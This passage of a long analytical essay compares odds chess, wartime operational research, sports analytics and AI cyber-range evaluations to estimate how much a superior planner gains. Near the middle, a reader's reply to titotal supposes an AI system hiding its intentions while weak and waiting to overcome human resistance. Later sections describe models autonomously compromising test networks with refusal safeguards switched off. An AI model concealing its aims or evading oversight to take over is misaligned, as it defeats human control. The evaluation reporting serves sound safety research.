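The developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's methods, first moved towards this with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. They then retrained the network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play, as Marcogio9 (2024) describes in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*.

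A problem remained in the search. With more time to look ahead, the program at first played better at odds and then worse, because a deeper search found the defence to its own best traps. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixed this by treating the two sides differently. On its own turns, the program searches as usual. On the opponent's turns, it searches as usual for a small number of visits, N, and then freezes the result. After that it samples each reply a with probability

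> P(a) = N(a) / N

where N(a) is the number of those first N visits that went to reply a.

Suppose N is 10 and a trap has only one defence. In its first ten visits, the search tries the natural, losing reply seven times and the defence three times. An ordinary search would soon send nearly all its later visits to the defence and reject the trap. Joshi's search keeps the 7:3 split however long it runs. If the trap scores +1 when it works and −1 when it fails, its average stays at +0.4, and the program may well play it. The simulated opponent keeps making shallow mistakes while the program looks deeper for ways to punish them.

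Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against one fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Against people online, the new search was worth about 150 Elo points.

The program's moves often look wrong. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, although the retreat objectively worsens its position, and choosing pawn formations that hardly anyone has practised against. Keeping pieces on the board gives the human more chances to go wrong. But Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, points out that the program also often trades off an opponent's active pieces so that its pawns can hem in the rest. An equally strong opponent would probably punish many of these choices.

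### Results at knight odds

The exchange rate improved quickly once developers worked on it. The table gives results for engines that started without a knight.

| Engine and opponent | Time for each player | Engine's wins, draws, losses | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, three matches against grandmasters | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 3, 8, 10 | 33% |
| Leela, David Navara, March 2024 | 5 minutes + 3 seconds, later less | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
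| Leela, Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes + 10 seconds | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Leela, Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
| Leela, Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 8, 1, 0 | 94% |
| Leela, Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |

Marcogio9 reports both the Komodo and the Lenderman results. If the grandmasters were equally strong, the improvement from the first result to the second is worth about 400 Elo points. Eighteen unofficial games against one player are weak evidence for such a precise figure, but it is clear that the results improved.

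Navara's win shows how much preparation could still help against Leela in early 2024. According to Sadler, Navara played through more than 250 of Leela's games by hand and settled on five rules, including exchanging queens when possible and keeping positions quiet. Navara won so comfortably that he shortened his own thinking time to give Leela a better chance.

Less than a year later, Caruana, then second in FIDE's rankings, lost 8.5–0.5 in blitz. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) records that result along with Benjamin's narrow win. Kaufman, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, compares Nakamura's 12.5% with the 4% that other members of the world's top 50 had scored in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

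Practice didn't always help. Blass found that one international master, who had shown he could beat the program, lost 169 of 177 games in the second half of January 2025 and won two.

### A rook down at tournament speed

The best test at slow time limits took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Nineteen strong players played Leela at a chess club, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Prize money gave them a reason to try, and playing together in one room ruled out secret help from engines. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that in the 31 games Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against a field with an average rating of 2166. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to a dozen games running at once.

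That score corresponds to a rating of 2321. Against titled players, Leela performed at 2417. Part of the difference arises because Leela often allows a draw by repetition when the opening has gone well for the human, and weaker players take the draw while stronger ones play on and risk losing.

The humans who won simplified into endgames where the extra material decided the game. Nobody won with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. Anyone who starts a rook up and wins will usually score high anyway, because Lichess calculates accuracy from how much each move reduces a player's chances of winning. Still, the losers rarely made obvious blunders. Leela typically gradually reduced the handicap until one serious human error made the game close, and then won through a series of smaller errors.

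Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his own computers, estimates these break-even ratings for classical chess:

| Leela starts without | Human's extra material, by the usual count | Break-even rating |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 8% | about 2600 |
| A rook | 15% | about 2400 |
| Two knights | 18% | about 2000 |

The rook figure has the best support, though it is higher than Leela's overall performance of 2321. Kaufman reasons that the players were stronger than their ratings, because 12 of the 17 who received a rook were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. The knight figure relies on far fewer slow games. The two-knight figure has even less support, since Leela performed at only 1743 in its five games at that handicap, and one of its draws was due to a computer crash.

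Sanders's rule of thumb is fairly accurate for a rook. It subtracts 200 rating points per pawn, so giving up a rook, worth five pawns, lowers a rating of 3500 to 2500, close to Kaufman's figure of 2400. The rule is less accurate for a queen. Sanders expected AlphaZero to play at about 1500 without its queen, but Kaufman reckons that a human now needs nearly the strength of an international master to break even at queen odds in blitz. Against an engine of that strength, a grandmaster rated 2500 would score perhaps 64% in blitz, far below the 300 to 1 odds implied by Sanders's estimate.

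### What more time is worth to the human

Leela always plays quickly, so a slower game mainly helps the human. At rook odds in blitz, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Their average rating was 2714, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2909. In the slower Jerusalem games, its performance rating with the same handicap was 2321. Kaufman puts the difference at about 600 Elo points, slightly more than the 500 that players usually gain from the slower pace.

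The comparison mixes the effect of time with that of opponent strength, because the blitz opponents were also far stronger than the Jerusalem field, and Leela tends to perform better against stronger opponents. Nakamura's results still suggest that time has a large effect. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura lost 9.5–4.5 at rook odds in blitz, even though he had White in eight of the fourteen games. Nakamura had lost 14–2 at knight odds, but Kaufman thought ten minutes plus five seconds a move would make that match even. Another forum member doubted this, because it would mean the extra time made Nakamura 338 points stronger.

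In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played at three minutes a game, so Kaufman allowed an extra second a move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the new limit. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, came out ahead. He won 20–14 after losing on the first day. Leela Chess Zero reports that Leela performed more than 100 points better at the faster limits, though many players also had more experience by the time they played the slower games. Kaufman then opened a similar challenge with both knights missing.

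The chess programmer Christopher Whittington (2026) thought such games proved little. He wrote in *Queen for Knight challenge* that players make "dumb errors of blindness" at that speed and should play at 30 or 60 minutes instead. Kaufman replied that strong players won't play long games for small prizes, and that secret engine use is harder to detect in long games. He agreed that a program's rating would drop by several hundred points at long time limits.

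Whittington is right that blitz results are weak evidence of what careful opponents would allow. But many real decisions are rushed, like those in the US Air Force's planning experiments. A superhuman planner would gain most where it could force quick decisions, and an opponent who could slow the conflict down would reduce that gain.

### Handicaps that remain too large

A full queen is now close to the most that better play can make up for. Starting without its queen in one-minute games against players rated above 3000 on Lichess's bullet scale, Leela won 338, drew 50 and lost 58 between November 2024 and January 2025. But Kaufman said the best players needed only one extra second a move, or two minutes instead of one, to come out ahead. In his experience, a human usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose at this handicap. With an hour to think, Sanders's grandmaster would probably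 still win easily.

Leela Chess Zero has improved a lot at queen odds. An early post from the project, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, put the program at about 1800 on Lichess's rapid scale when it played without a queen. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that a larger network in December 2025 added about 50 points in tests against other programs. At rook odds, the network had not improved for a year, and the recent gains came from better search.

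Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) lists far larger handicaps that players can choose, up to a queen and both rooks. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* collects results at many of them and warns that these results probably overstate the program's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or move to a smaller handicap, while those who lose keep playing. Players also copy Leela's fast pace, and resign early because they can simply play again.

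In the discussion below those data, a reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess described beating Leela, after about ten attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader attributed the win to how few options Leela had with only a queen and two rooks besides its king and pawns. After a few exchanges, it had so few possible moves that a beginner could check each one for danger. Skill therefore helps less as material is lost, because it works by choosing among options and each missing piece removes some of them.

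It is unclear how much further the programs could improve. The person who compiled the data expects a moderate improvement but not a huge one, and suggests that Leela could study a particular player's past games. At present it exploits mistakes that people make in general.

Blass, in *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, is more sceptical about engines' chances against the best humans. He thinks those players would win classical matches at knight odds, and that if they scored 50% at some handicap, they would learn from the match and do better in the next. This is compatible with Kaufman's figure of 2600, since the world's best players are rated well above that.

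### Where real conflict differs from odds chess

Taken literally, the Jerusalem result means that about 15% more material offsets a rating gap of more than 1,000 points. That percentage can't be carried over to soldiers or missiles. Even a small deficit in chess is serious, because the side that is ahead can trade pieces evenly until its surplus decides the game. In war, as titotal points out, generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered. War also depends on surprise, terrain and supply, which chess leaves out.

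Leela's success also depended on models of its opponents. An enormous number of human chess games are on record, so developers could build imitations of human players and train Leela against them as often as they liked. A planner has far fewer examples of how a particular government behaves in war, and that government may change its leaders or methods. Relying on a wrong model can leave a planner worse off than playing safe, as happened to the poker program StratFormer against some opponents.

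Kaufman would not pay his odds-chess prize to anyone suspected of using an engine, because a player who could consult Stockfish would easily win with an extra rook. No such rule stops a state from using a planner of its own. If the defender has more resources than the attacker but a somewhat weaker planner, it may need only to avoid serious mistakes until its resources decide the conflict.

A defender may not need to win, since a country that wants to keep its territory or its government may be content with a stalemate. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found it fairly easy to draw, because Leela would usually accept a repetition while it was far behind, though drawing didn't win them the prize. Break-even ratings count a draw as half a point, so they overstate what the weaker side can achieve if it has to win outright.

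Outside chess, either side can also change how much material each has. A defender can mobilise reserves, find allies, cut off an attacker's electricity or refuse to fight on the attacker's terms. An attacker can recruit allies, steal resources or persuade part of the other side to defect. titotal grants that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side, but argues that an AI system caught early could face the world's militaries while it still relied on people for electricity and computers.

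A reader of titotal's essay replied that such a system would not reveal itself while it was weak, and that catching it is also a contest of intelligence. In odds chess, the organiser fixes the handicap and both players know when the game has started. A system that could hide its intentions might wait until the handicap was small enough to overcome. If its opponents detected it sooner, it would have to fight with the resources it had then.

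## What wartime analysts and sports statisticians found that practitioners had missed

Armies at war and professional sports teams have strong reasons to look for better methods. If competition removes large mistakes, outsiders using ordinary mathematics should find few in either field. The Second World War provided a test of this when Britain, and then the United States, attached civilian scientists to military headquarters. The scientists studied how the forces used the equipment they already had, work that became known as operational research.

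According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), the physicist Patrick Blackett set up an operational research section in June 1941 at Coastal Command, which flew against German submarines, and a department at the Admiralty the following January. *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), by Morse and Kimball, who had worked in the US Navy's group, gives the fullest account of methods and results. Several of its cases come close to measuring strategic slack directly, because the forces stayed the same and only their use changed.

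### Where a depth charge should explode

A depth charge explodes at a preset depth. Aircrews could not change the setting during an attack, so they had to use one setting for every submarine they met. Some squadrons chose 150 feet, presumably because they expected the submarine to have dived. But a crew cannot see a submarine that deep and so will not attack it, and an explosion at 150 feet only shakes a submarine near the surface. The squadrons then compromised on 50 feet, and the argument went on for a year.

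A numerical analysis settled it. In symbols, the chance of a kill with setting d is

> sum over s of P(s) × P(on target, given s) × P(lethal, given d and s)

where s is the state of the submarine when the charges fall: surfaced, just submerged, or long gone. A crew that sets its charges for where a submarine will probably be considers only the first factor. Morse and Kimball report that 40% of attacks caught the submarine on the surface and another 10% caught it partly visible. That would have made 50 feet a reasonable compromise, except that crews were much more accurate against submarines they could see.

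The US Navy report *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946) gives figures for the other two factors in its chapter *Attacks by Aircraft*. A minute after diving, a German U-boat could be anywhere in an area of about 270,000 square feet. Four well-spaced depth charges covered about 30,000 square feet, and the aircraft's crew also did not know the U-boat's depth. A standard 350-pound charge was lethal only within about 17½ feet of the hull. A charge that exploded at a depth of 50 feet was more than 30 feet below a surfaced U-boat, so it would probably fail even if perfectly aimed.

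A bigger charge might have solved the problem, but according to an account from Lancaster University, the necessary increase was impractical. The analysts instead recommended changing the depth setting from 50 to 25 feet, which they predicted would at least triple the success of the average attack. They also told pilots not to drop their charges if the submarine had been underwater for more than half a minute. Within a few months, success had more than doubled. Popular accounts often give larger figures. HistoryNet, for example, reports an instant fivefold gain.

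American records point the same way. Between July and December 1942, 11% of independent US air attacks sank or damaged the U-boat. Among the 39 attacks that still used the 50-foot setting, the figure was 3%, which means a single success. The results also varied enormously with the state of the target:

| State of the U-boat when attacked | Attacks | Sunk or damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Fully surfaced | 17 | 41% |
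| Decks awash | 7 | 29% |
| Only stern or conning tower showing | 22 | 32% |
| Submerged for up to 15 seconds | 38 | 3% |
| Submerged for 15 to 30 seconds | 25 | 4% |
| Submerged for more than 30 seconds | 34 | 0% |

Most of these crews were already using the shallow setting, which made deep targets even harder to hit. The table therefore makes attacks on deep U-boats look less effective than they generally were, though most would have failed anyway because crews were unsure of the U-boat's position.

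The effect of the depth setting on later results is hard to isolate. In the first seven months of 1943, the share of US attacks that sank or damaged a U-boat rose to 25%, but the share that caught the U-boat fully surfaced also rose, from about 10% to 35%. American fuzes also fired too deep, at about 40 feet on average when set for 25. American charges achieved only about half to two thirds of the kills that theory predicted, while British charges, which fired at nearly the right depth, achieved 73% to 98%.

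### Why larger convoys lost a smaller share of their ships

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys, groups protected by warships. A large convoy was a big target, turned clumsily and crowded the ports when it arrived. But an attack sank about as many ships from a large convoy as from a small one, so the large convoy lost a smaller share. If an attack sinks five ships, a convoy of 25 loses a fifth of its ships and a convoy of 50 loses a tenth. Large convoys seemed to have no advantage when judged by the number of ships sunk per attack, but Morse and Kimball point out that this was the wrong comparison. The relevant figure was the percentage of all ships crossing the ocean that failed to arrive.

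*Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, another chapter of the US Navy report, tests the idea on 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943:

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average number of escorts | Average number of ships sunk |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

A ship in the largest convoys faced about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest, although the largest convoys had hardly any more escorts.

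One reason is the reach of a torpedo. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards, fired from 2,000 yards to the side, passes through only three or four columns of ships. If a ship 140 yards long occupies each 800 yards of a column, the chance of hitting something in three columns is

> 1 − (1 − 140/800)³ ≈ 0.44

Once a convoy has four columns, adding more on the far side doesn't increase the number of ships a U-boat hits per salvo, unless its torpedoes have a much longer range.

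Grouping ships into larger convoys also meant that U-boats found convoys less often. U-boats could see or hear a larger convoy from further away, but by the chapter's estimate, detection range grew only with the cube root of the number of ships. Doubling the size of every convoy halves the number of convoys at sea and increases the detection range by 26%, so U-boats make about 37% fewer contacts.

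The third advantage comes from geometry. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the analysts found that a U-boat's chance of getting through the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's perimeter. If ships keep the same spacing, a convoy's area grows in proportion to the number of ships, but its perimeter only with the square root of that number. Doubling the number of ships therefore lengthens the perimeter by at most 41%.

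In practice the increase was smaller, because the escorts sailed well outside the merchant ships. If a round convoy is 3 miles across and its escorts patrol a ring 3½ miles further out, the ring is about 31 miles long, close to the roughly 32 miles that the US report's figures imply for convoys of the period. A convoy with twice as many ships is 4.2 miles across, and its ring is about 35 miles long, only 12% longer. If two of the smaller convoys merge, each bringing six escorts, they have one escort for every 3 miles of the ring instead of one for every 5.

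Adding escorts to a convoy both reduced merchant losses and increased U-boat losses. Morse and Kimball found that, across the middle range of the data, an attack by u U-boats on a convoy with e escorts sank merchant ships roughly in proportion to u/e, while the escorts sank U-boats in proportion to u × e. The number of U-boats sunk for each merchant ship lost therefore rose with e². Doubling the escorts halved the merchant losses in each attack and doubled the U-boat losses, so four times as many U-boats were sunk for each merchant ship lost.

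The US report combines these effects in a model that keeps the total number of ships, escorts and aircraft fixed. In the model, a ship in a 90-ship convoy faces about a tenth of the risk of a ship in a 30-ship convoy. The larger convoy and escort cut the risk by a factor of about three, and concentrating the air cover cuts it by about the same factor again. The report estimates the effect of air cover from curves drawn partly by judgement. The measured reduction to a third is much better supported, although it too rests on a fairly small number of sinkings.

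After seeing the figures, the authorities increased the average size of convoys. The gain was much greater than predicted, because attacks on North Atlantic convoys were no longer worthwhile and the U-boats went elsewhere. But escort carriers arrived in the same period, and aircraft received radar that U-boats could not yet detect, so nobody can say how much of the victory was due to larger convoys.

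Larger convoys also kept ships in port longer. Suppose each ship spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port, and larger convoys extend its time in port to 20 days. It then makes a sixth fewer voyages, which in the short run reduces the cargo delivered as much as sinking a sixth of the fleet would. Officers who resisted large convoys were weighing a real drawback, even if they misjudged the risk.

### Looking for factors of three

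Morse and Kimball turned this kind of search into a rule. They advised analysts to estimate the best result an operation could achieve in theory and compare it with the actual result. If the two were within a "hemibel", a factor of about 3 (the square root of ten, or half a bel), refining the details was very unlikely to help much. If the gap was larger, something was probably wrong, and rough figures were good enough to show it.

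Their standard example is search. The area that a searcher effectively covers in an hour or a day is called the sweep rate:

> Actual sweep rate = C × A / (T × N)

> Theoretical sweep rate = 2 × R × v

C is the number of contacts, A the area, T the total search time and N the number of enemy craft thought to be there. R is the range at which the searcher can detect them, and v is the searcher's speed. A submarine looking for merchant ships travelled about 200 miles a day and could see them 15 to 20 miles away, so it could search 6,000 to 8,000 square miles a day. In two of the areas studied, submarines achieved about that rate, so they had almost no room to improve at this task.

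Aircraft looking for U-boats did far worse. At 150 knots, with a visual range of 10 miles, they should have covered 3,000 square miles an hour, but they usually managed closer to 300. Morse and Kimball attribute at least a factor of three of the shortfall to U-boats spending time underwater. They put much of the rest down to bored lookouts, since a crew could fly for hundreds of hours without a sighting.

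One region was a further three times worse. Crews there did three quarters of their flying close to shore and less than 1% in the outermost zone, where an hour in the air produced ten times as many sightings. Planners had seen that most sightings came from inshore but had not noticed that this was because most of the flying was done there. When they moved some flights out to sea, the U-boats there became more careful, but an hour offshore still produced about three times as many sightings as an hour inshore.

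The rule is an early way of measuring slack as a ratio, but the theoretical maximum overstates what the searching side can achieve. It assumes that U-boats stay on the surface (a cooperative b, in the earlier formulas), and no plan could force them to do so. A tenfold gap therefore did not mean that better tactics could produce ten times as many sightings.

The same approach showed where aircraft did most good. These are Morse and Kimball's estimates for British aircraft in the second half of 1942:

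| Use of aircraft | Merchant ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Escorting convoys under threat of attack | about 30 |
| Hunting U-boats in the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | about 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

The best use was thirty times as effective as the worst. Not every aircraft could be moved to the best use, because only about a tenth of convoys were under threat at any time, and some bombers could reach the bases but could not serve as escorts. Still, the estimates could not plausibly be wrong by enough to make bombing the bases a good use of an aircraft that could also escort convoys.

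### Fourth downs and three-point shots

Professional sport has complete records, fixed rules and teams that pay heavily for small advantages. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth it can kick the ball away, kick for three points if it is close enough, or "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards. If that fails, the opponent takes over at that spot on the field.

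The economist David Romer studied this choice in *Do Firms Maximize?* (2006), using more than 700 National Football League games from 1998 to 2000. Romer first estimated the value of having the ball at each point on the field, defined as the points a team could expect to score minus those its opponent could expect, including after later changes of possession. Each position's value depends on the values of the positions that follow, so Romer solved for all of them together using dynamic programming. The study covered only the first quarter of each game, when teams should maximise points without worrying about the clock. Since teams rarely went for it on fourth down, Romer estimated their chances of success from similar third downs.

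Teams kicked in 959 of the 1,068 cases where the calculation favoured going for it, and went for it in only nine of the 1,604 cases where it favoured kicking. Romer estimated that better choices would raise a typical team's chance of winning a game by about 2.1 percentage points, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. A team could have made this gain without spending anything, but it amounts to only about 15 points on the Elo scale, which is far below a hemibel and tiny compared with what Go professionals were losing in the opening.

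Teams left this gain unused for decades. Virgil Carter, a professional quarterback, and Robert Machol, an operational researcher, argued in *Optimal Strategy on Fourth Down* (1978) that teams kicked too often. Four decades later, Yam and Lopez estimated in *What Was Lost?* (2019) that better fourth-down choices were still worth about 0.4 wins a season to the average team. Teams didn't change their habits much until around then. By the early 2020s, they were going for it roughly 50% more often than in the mid-2010s.

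Coaches may have understood the odds better than their choices suggest. A coach who goes for it and fails takes more blame than one who kicks and loses, because everyone expects the kick. If so, the mistake comes from coaches' incentives, and a cleverer planner wouldn't fix it unless it also took over the decision. The size of the mistake is also disputed. Brill, Yurko and Wyner, in *Analytics, Have Some Humility* (2023), find that estimates of the chance of winning are so uncertain that the best choice is often much less clear than sports analysts claim.

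Basketball teams left a larger gain unused, though not for as long as people often suppose. The National Basketball Association introduced the three-point shot in the 1979–80 season. Its records show how teams took it up:

| Season | Three-point attempts per team per game | Accuracy | Points per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–80 | 2.8 | 28% | 0.84 |
| 1989–90 | 6.6 | 33% | 0.99 |
| 1999–2000 | 13.7 | 35% | 1.06 |
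| 2009–10 | 18.1 | 36% | 1.07 |
| 2019–20 | 34.1 | 36% | 1.07 |

Teams were right to avoid the three-point shot at first, because an ordinary two-point attempt earned nearly a point on average. By the late 1990s, a three-point attempt was clearly better than a long two-point attempt, which players made about 40% of the time, for an average of 0.8 points. Yet teams kept taking many long twos for another fifteen years or so.

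Replacing ten of those a game with threes at the usual accuracy would have added about 2.6 points a game, enough for perhaps seven more wins over an 82-game season. That estimate is probably too high, since the extra shots would have been harder and defenders would have moved out to meet them. Every team now shoots this way, so none gains an advantage from it.

### How far the evidence stretches

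Morse and Kimball chose their examples to show what operational research could do, and successes are easier to remember than failures. But they do include one calculation that failed. Early estimates suggested that nets hung from booms would protect a merchant ship from 44% of torpedoes, and the Allies fitted them to about 600 ships. Of 25 such ships that U-boats torpedoed, at least 12 did not have their nets out at the time. The nets saved the equivalent of about three and a half ships and cargoes, but fitting them cost about twice what those were worth. The original calculation was correct in what it covered, but it left out how crews would behave.

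Some of the wartime gains also came from new equipment. The historian Colin Baxter notes that Coastal Command had only one confirmed U-boat kill before 1942, and emphasises the depth charge filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive. According to the US report, Torpex increased the lethal radius of a 350-pound charge from 17½ to 22 feet. A better depth setting made more difference once the charges were effective enough. New data also mattered, because no one could have compared convoy sizes until enough ships had been sunk.

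Even after these deductions, considerable room for improvement remains. Turning a dial produced a twofold gain in a campaign on which Britain's survival depended, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pressure alone removes large errors. Germany was under the same pressure and did no better. According to the Air Ministry, its armed forces had no equivalent of operational research.

Ordinary scientists found these gains with simple mathematics, so it is less clear what the gains imply for a superhuman planner. Morse and Kimball thought people had usually missed the answer because they looked at the problem from the wrong side, and seldom because the problem was complicated. Modern armed forces employ analysts of this kind, so the easiest improvements may already have been made. But the wartime groups were small and could study only a fraction of what the forces did. Blackett remarked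 that the analysts themselves had found the really vital problems, in a passage the Naval Submarine League quotes from Stephen Budiansky's book about him. If most problems go unnoticed until somebody looks, a planner that could examine every routine at once might find many more.

A superhuman strategist would still need someone to act on what it found. Air Marshal John Slessor, who opposed a recommendation from Blackett's group to move bombers to the Bay of Biscay, wrote that scientists "must stick to their lasts". Morse and Kimball tell of an analyst who saw soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits at two washing tubs and two rinsing tubs. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so the analyst suggested three tubs for washing and one for rinsing, and the queue practically disappeared. Morse and Kimball suspected that soldiers in the queue had noticed the same thing but had no way to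 tell anyone who could move the tubs.

The method also worked best on operations that forces repeated hundreds of times under similar conditions, such as patrols and bombing runs. Large battles are few and depend on many things at once, and Morse and Kimball expected strategy on that scale to remain an art. Commanders who settle on a successful method stop trying others, so past records can show whether a small change would help, but not whether an entirely different combination of actions would do better. The analysts had to judge that from theory, experiments and conversations with the people doing the fighting.

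## What AI has found in computer security

The wartime analysts did best with operations that military forces repeated hundreds of times. Computer security offers far more repetition, and AI has so far found more there than in any other real contest. States, companies and criminals compete in it for high stakes, so if competition removed large mistakes, few should have been left to find.

Attackers in computer security exploit vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what a system should prevent, such as reading another person's files. An attacker who learns of one can achieve more with the same equipment. In the earlier formulas, each flaw increases the defender's exploitability, and the defender can reduce it by repairing the flaw.

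### Why security suits machine search

Someone looking for flaws in a program can test attacks on a copy of the program itself, whereas a war planner has to search in a simulator and will be misled by its errors. The copy behaves like the original, so an attack that works on it will usually work on any computer with the same version and settings. The searcher can restore the copy after each failure, much as AlphaZero could return to a position and try another move. They can also run thousands of copies at once without alerting the target's owner.

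It is easy to check whether an attack works, because a test attack either reads the forbidden file or doesn't. OpenAI relies on this to evaluate models for security work. It gives a model the current release of an open-source project, asks for working demonstrations of the most damaging flaws the model can find, and grades how serious the flaws are and how accurately the model rates their severity. A failed attempt uses only computing time, as in mathematics.

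Whole organisations are harder to search. Outsiders can copy a company's software but not its passwords, its settings or the habits of its staff. They have to learn these during the attack, when a clumsy attempt may set off an alarm.

### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, tests how well models attack whole networks. It uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. The range simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI had planted a route into it.

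AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. This time AISI planted no route. The models received one goal, administrative control of the research systems, and no human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the outcome for three OpenAI models, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds the times and costs:

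| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The two Astra models did original security research during the attacks, testing hypotheses by experiment and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

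Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. The network had automated protection, but nobody was monitoring the network or responding to intrusions. A setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so AISI treats the runs as attacks by someone who already had a foothold. Zorz adds that one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, and that the network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. A smaller network gives an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in.

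The lack of defenders matters most, because it meant that Zero Energy didn't test evading detection, a skill in which the newer model had hardly improved. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security-testing company Irregular compared the same two generations of model. The average success rate on short exercises in finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but on exercises in evading detection it rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. AISI called Zero Energy hardened, but the word covers a wide range of security levels, and the setup error had removed the network's outer layer.

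Still, the model found a way through a network that professionals had designed to be secure and other professionals had checked, and it did so for less than the price of a day's work by any of them. Twelve successes in twelve runs rule out luck, but they don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty.

### Why success can come all at once

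The weaknesses in Zero Energy were there from the day AISI finished it. The room for a better attack was therefore the same in every test, and only the attackers' ability to use it changed.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in July, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. It solved each of 22 short challenges at least once, but only 7 of 11 long scenarios. It seems to have had trouble putting many steps together.

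Simple arithmetic shows why long attacks behave in this way. If an attack has n steps and a model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, then

> chance of completing the whole attack = pⁿ

The Last Ones has 32 steps, which gives:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
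| 99.9% | 97% |

If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally difficult and one failure ended the attempt, a model with a 90% chance of completing each step would rarely finish, while one with a 99.9% chance would almost always finish. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version of Mythos Preview doubled its successes on the task from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. Under these assumptions, that takes an improvement from 96.3% to 98.4% per step. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry a failed one, so the figures are only illustrative, but success on the whole task would still rise steeply with reliability per step.

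A planner's failure to find a winning strategy is weak evidence about what a slightly better planner would find. How much effort a planner needs to succeed is a better guide than how often it succeeds, as Timbers and colleagues proposed for games. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the newer one cost 61% less.

Better supporting software can also let a model use an opening that it otherwise couldn't. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) describes a test in which only one of the 18 models, Claude Mythos, broke into a live network. A cheap piece of software that helped the models organise the attack then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI allows that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different instructions, and regards all its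 results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

Military plans also have many steps, so the same arithmetic applies up to a point. But some steps fail because of weather or broken engines, and better planning can't raise p above the limit set by those failures.

### A surge in recorded flaws

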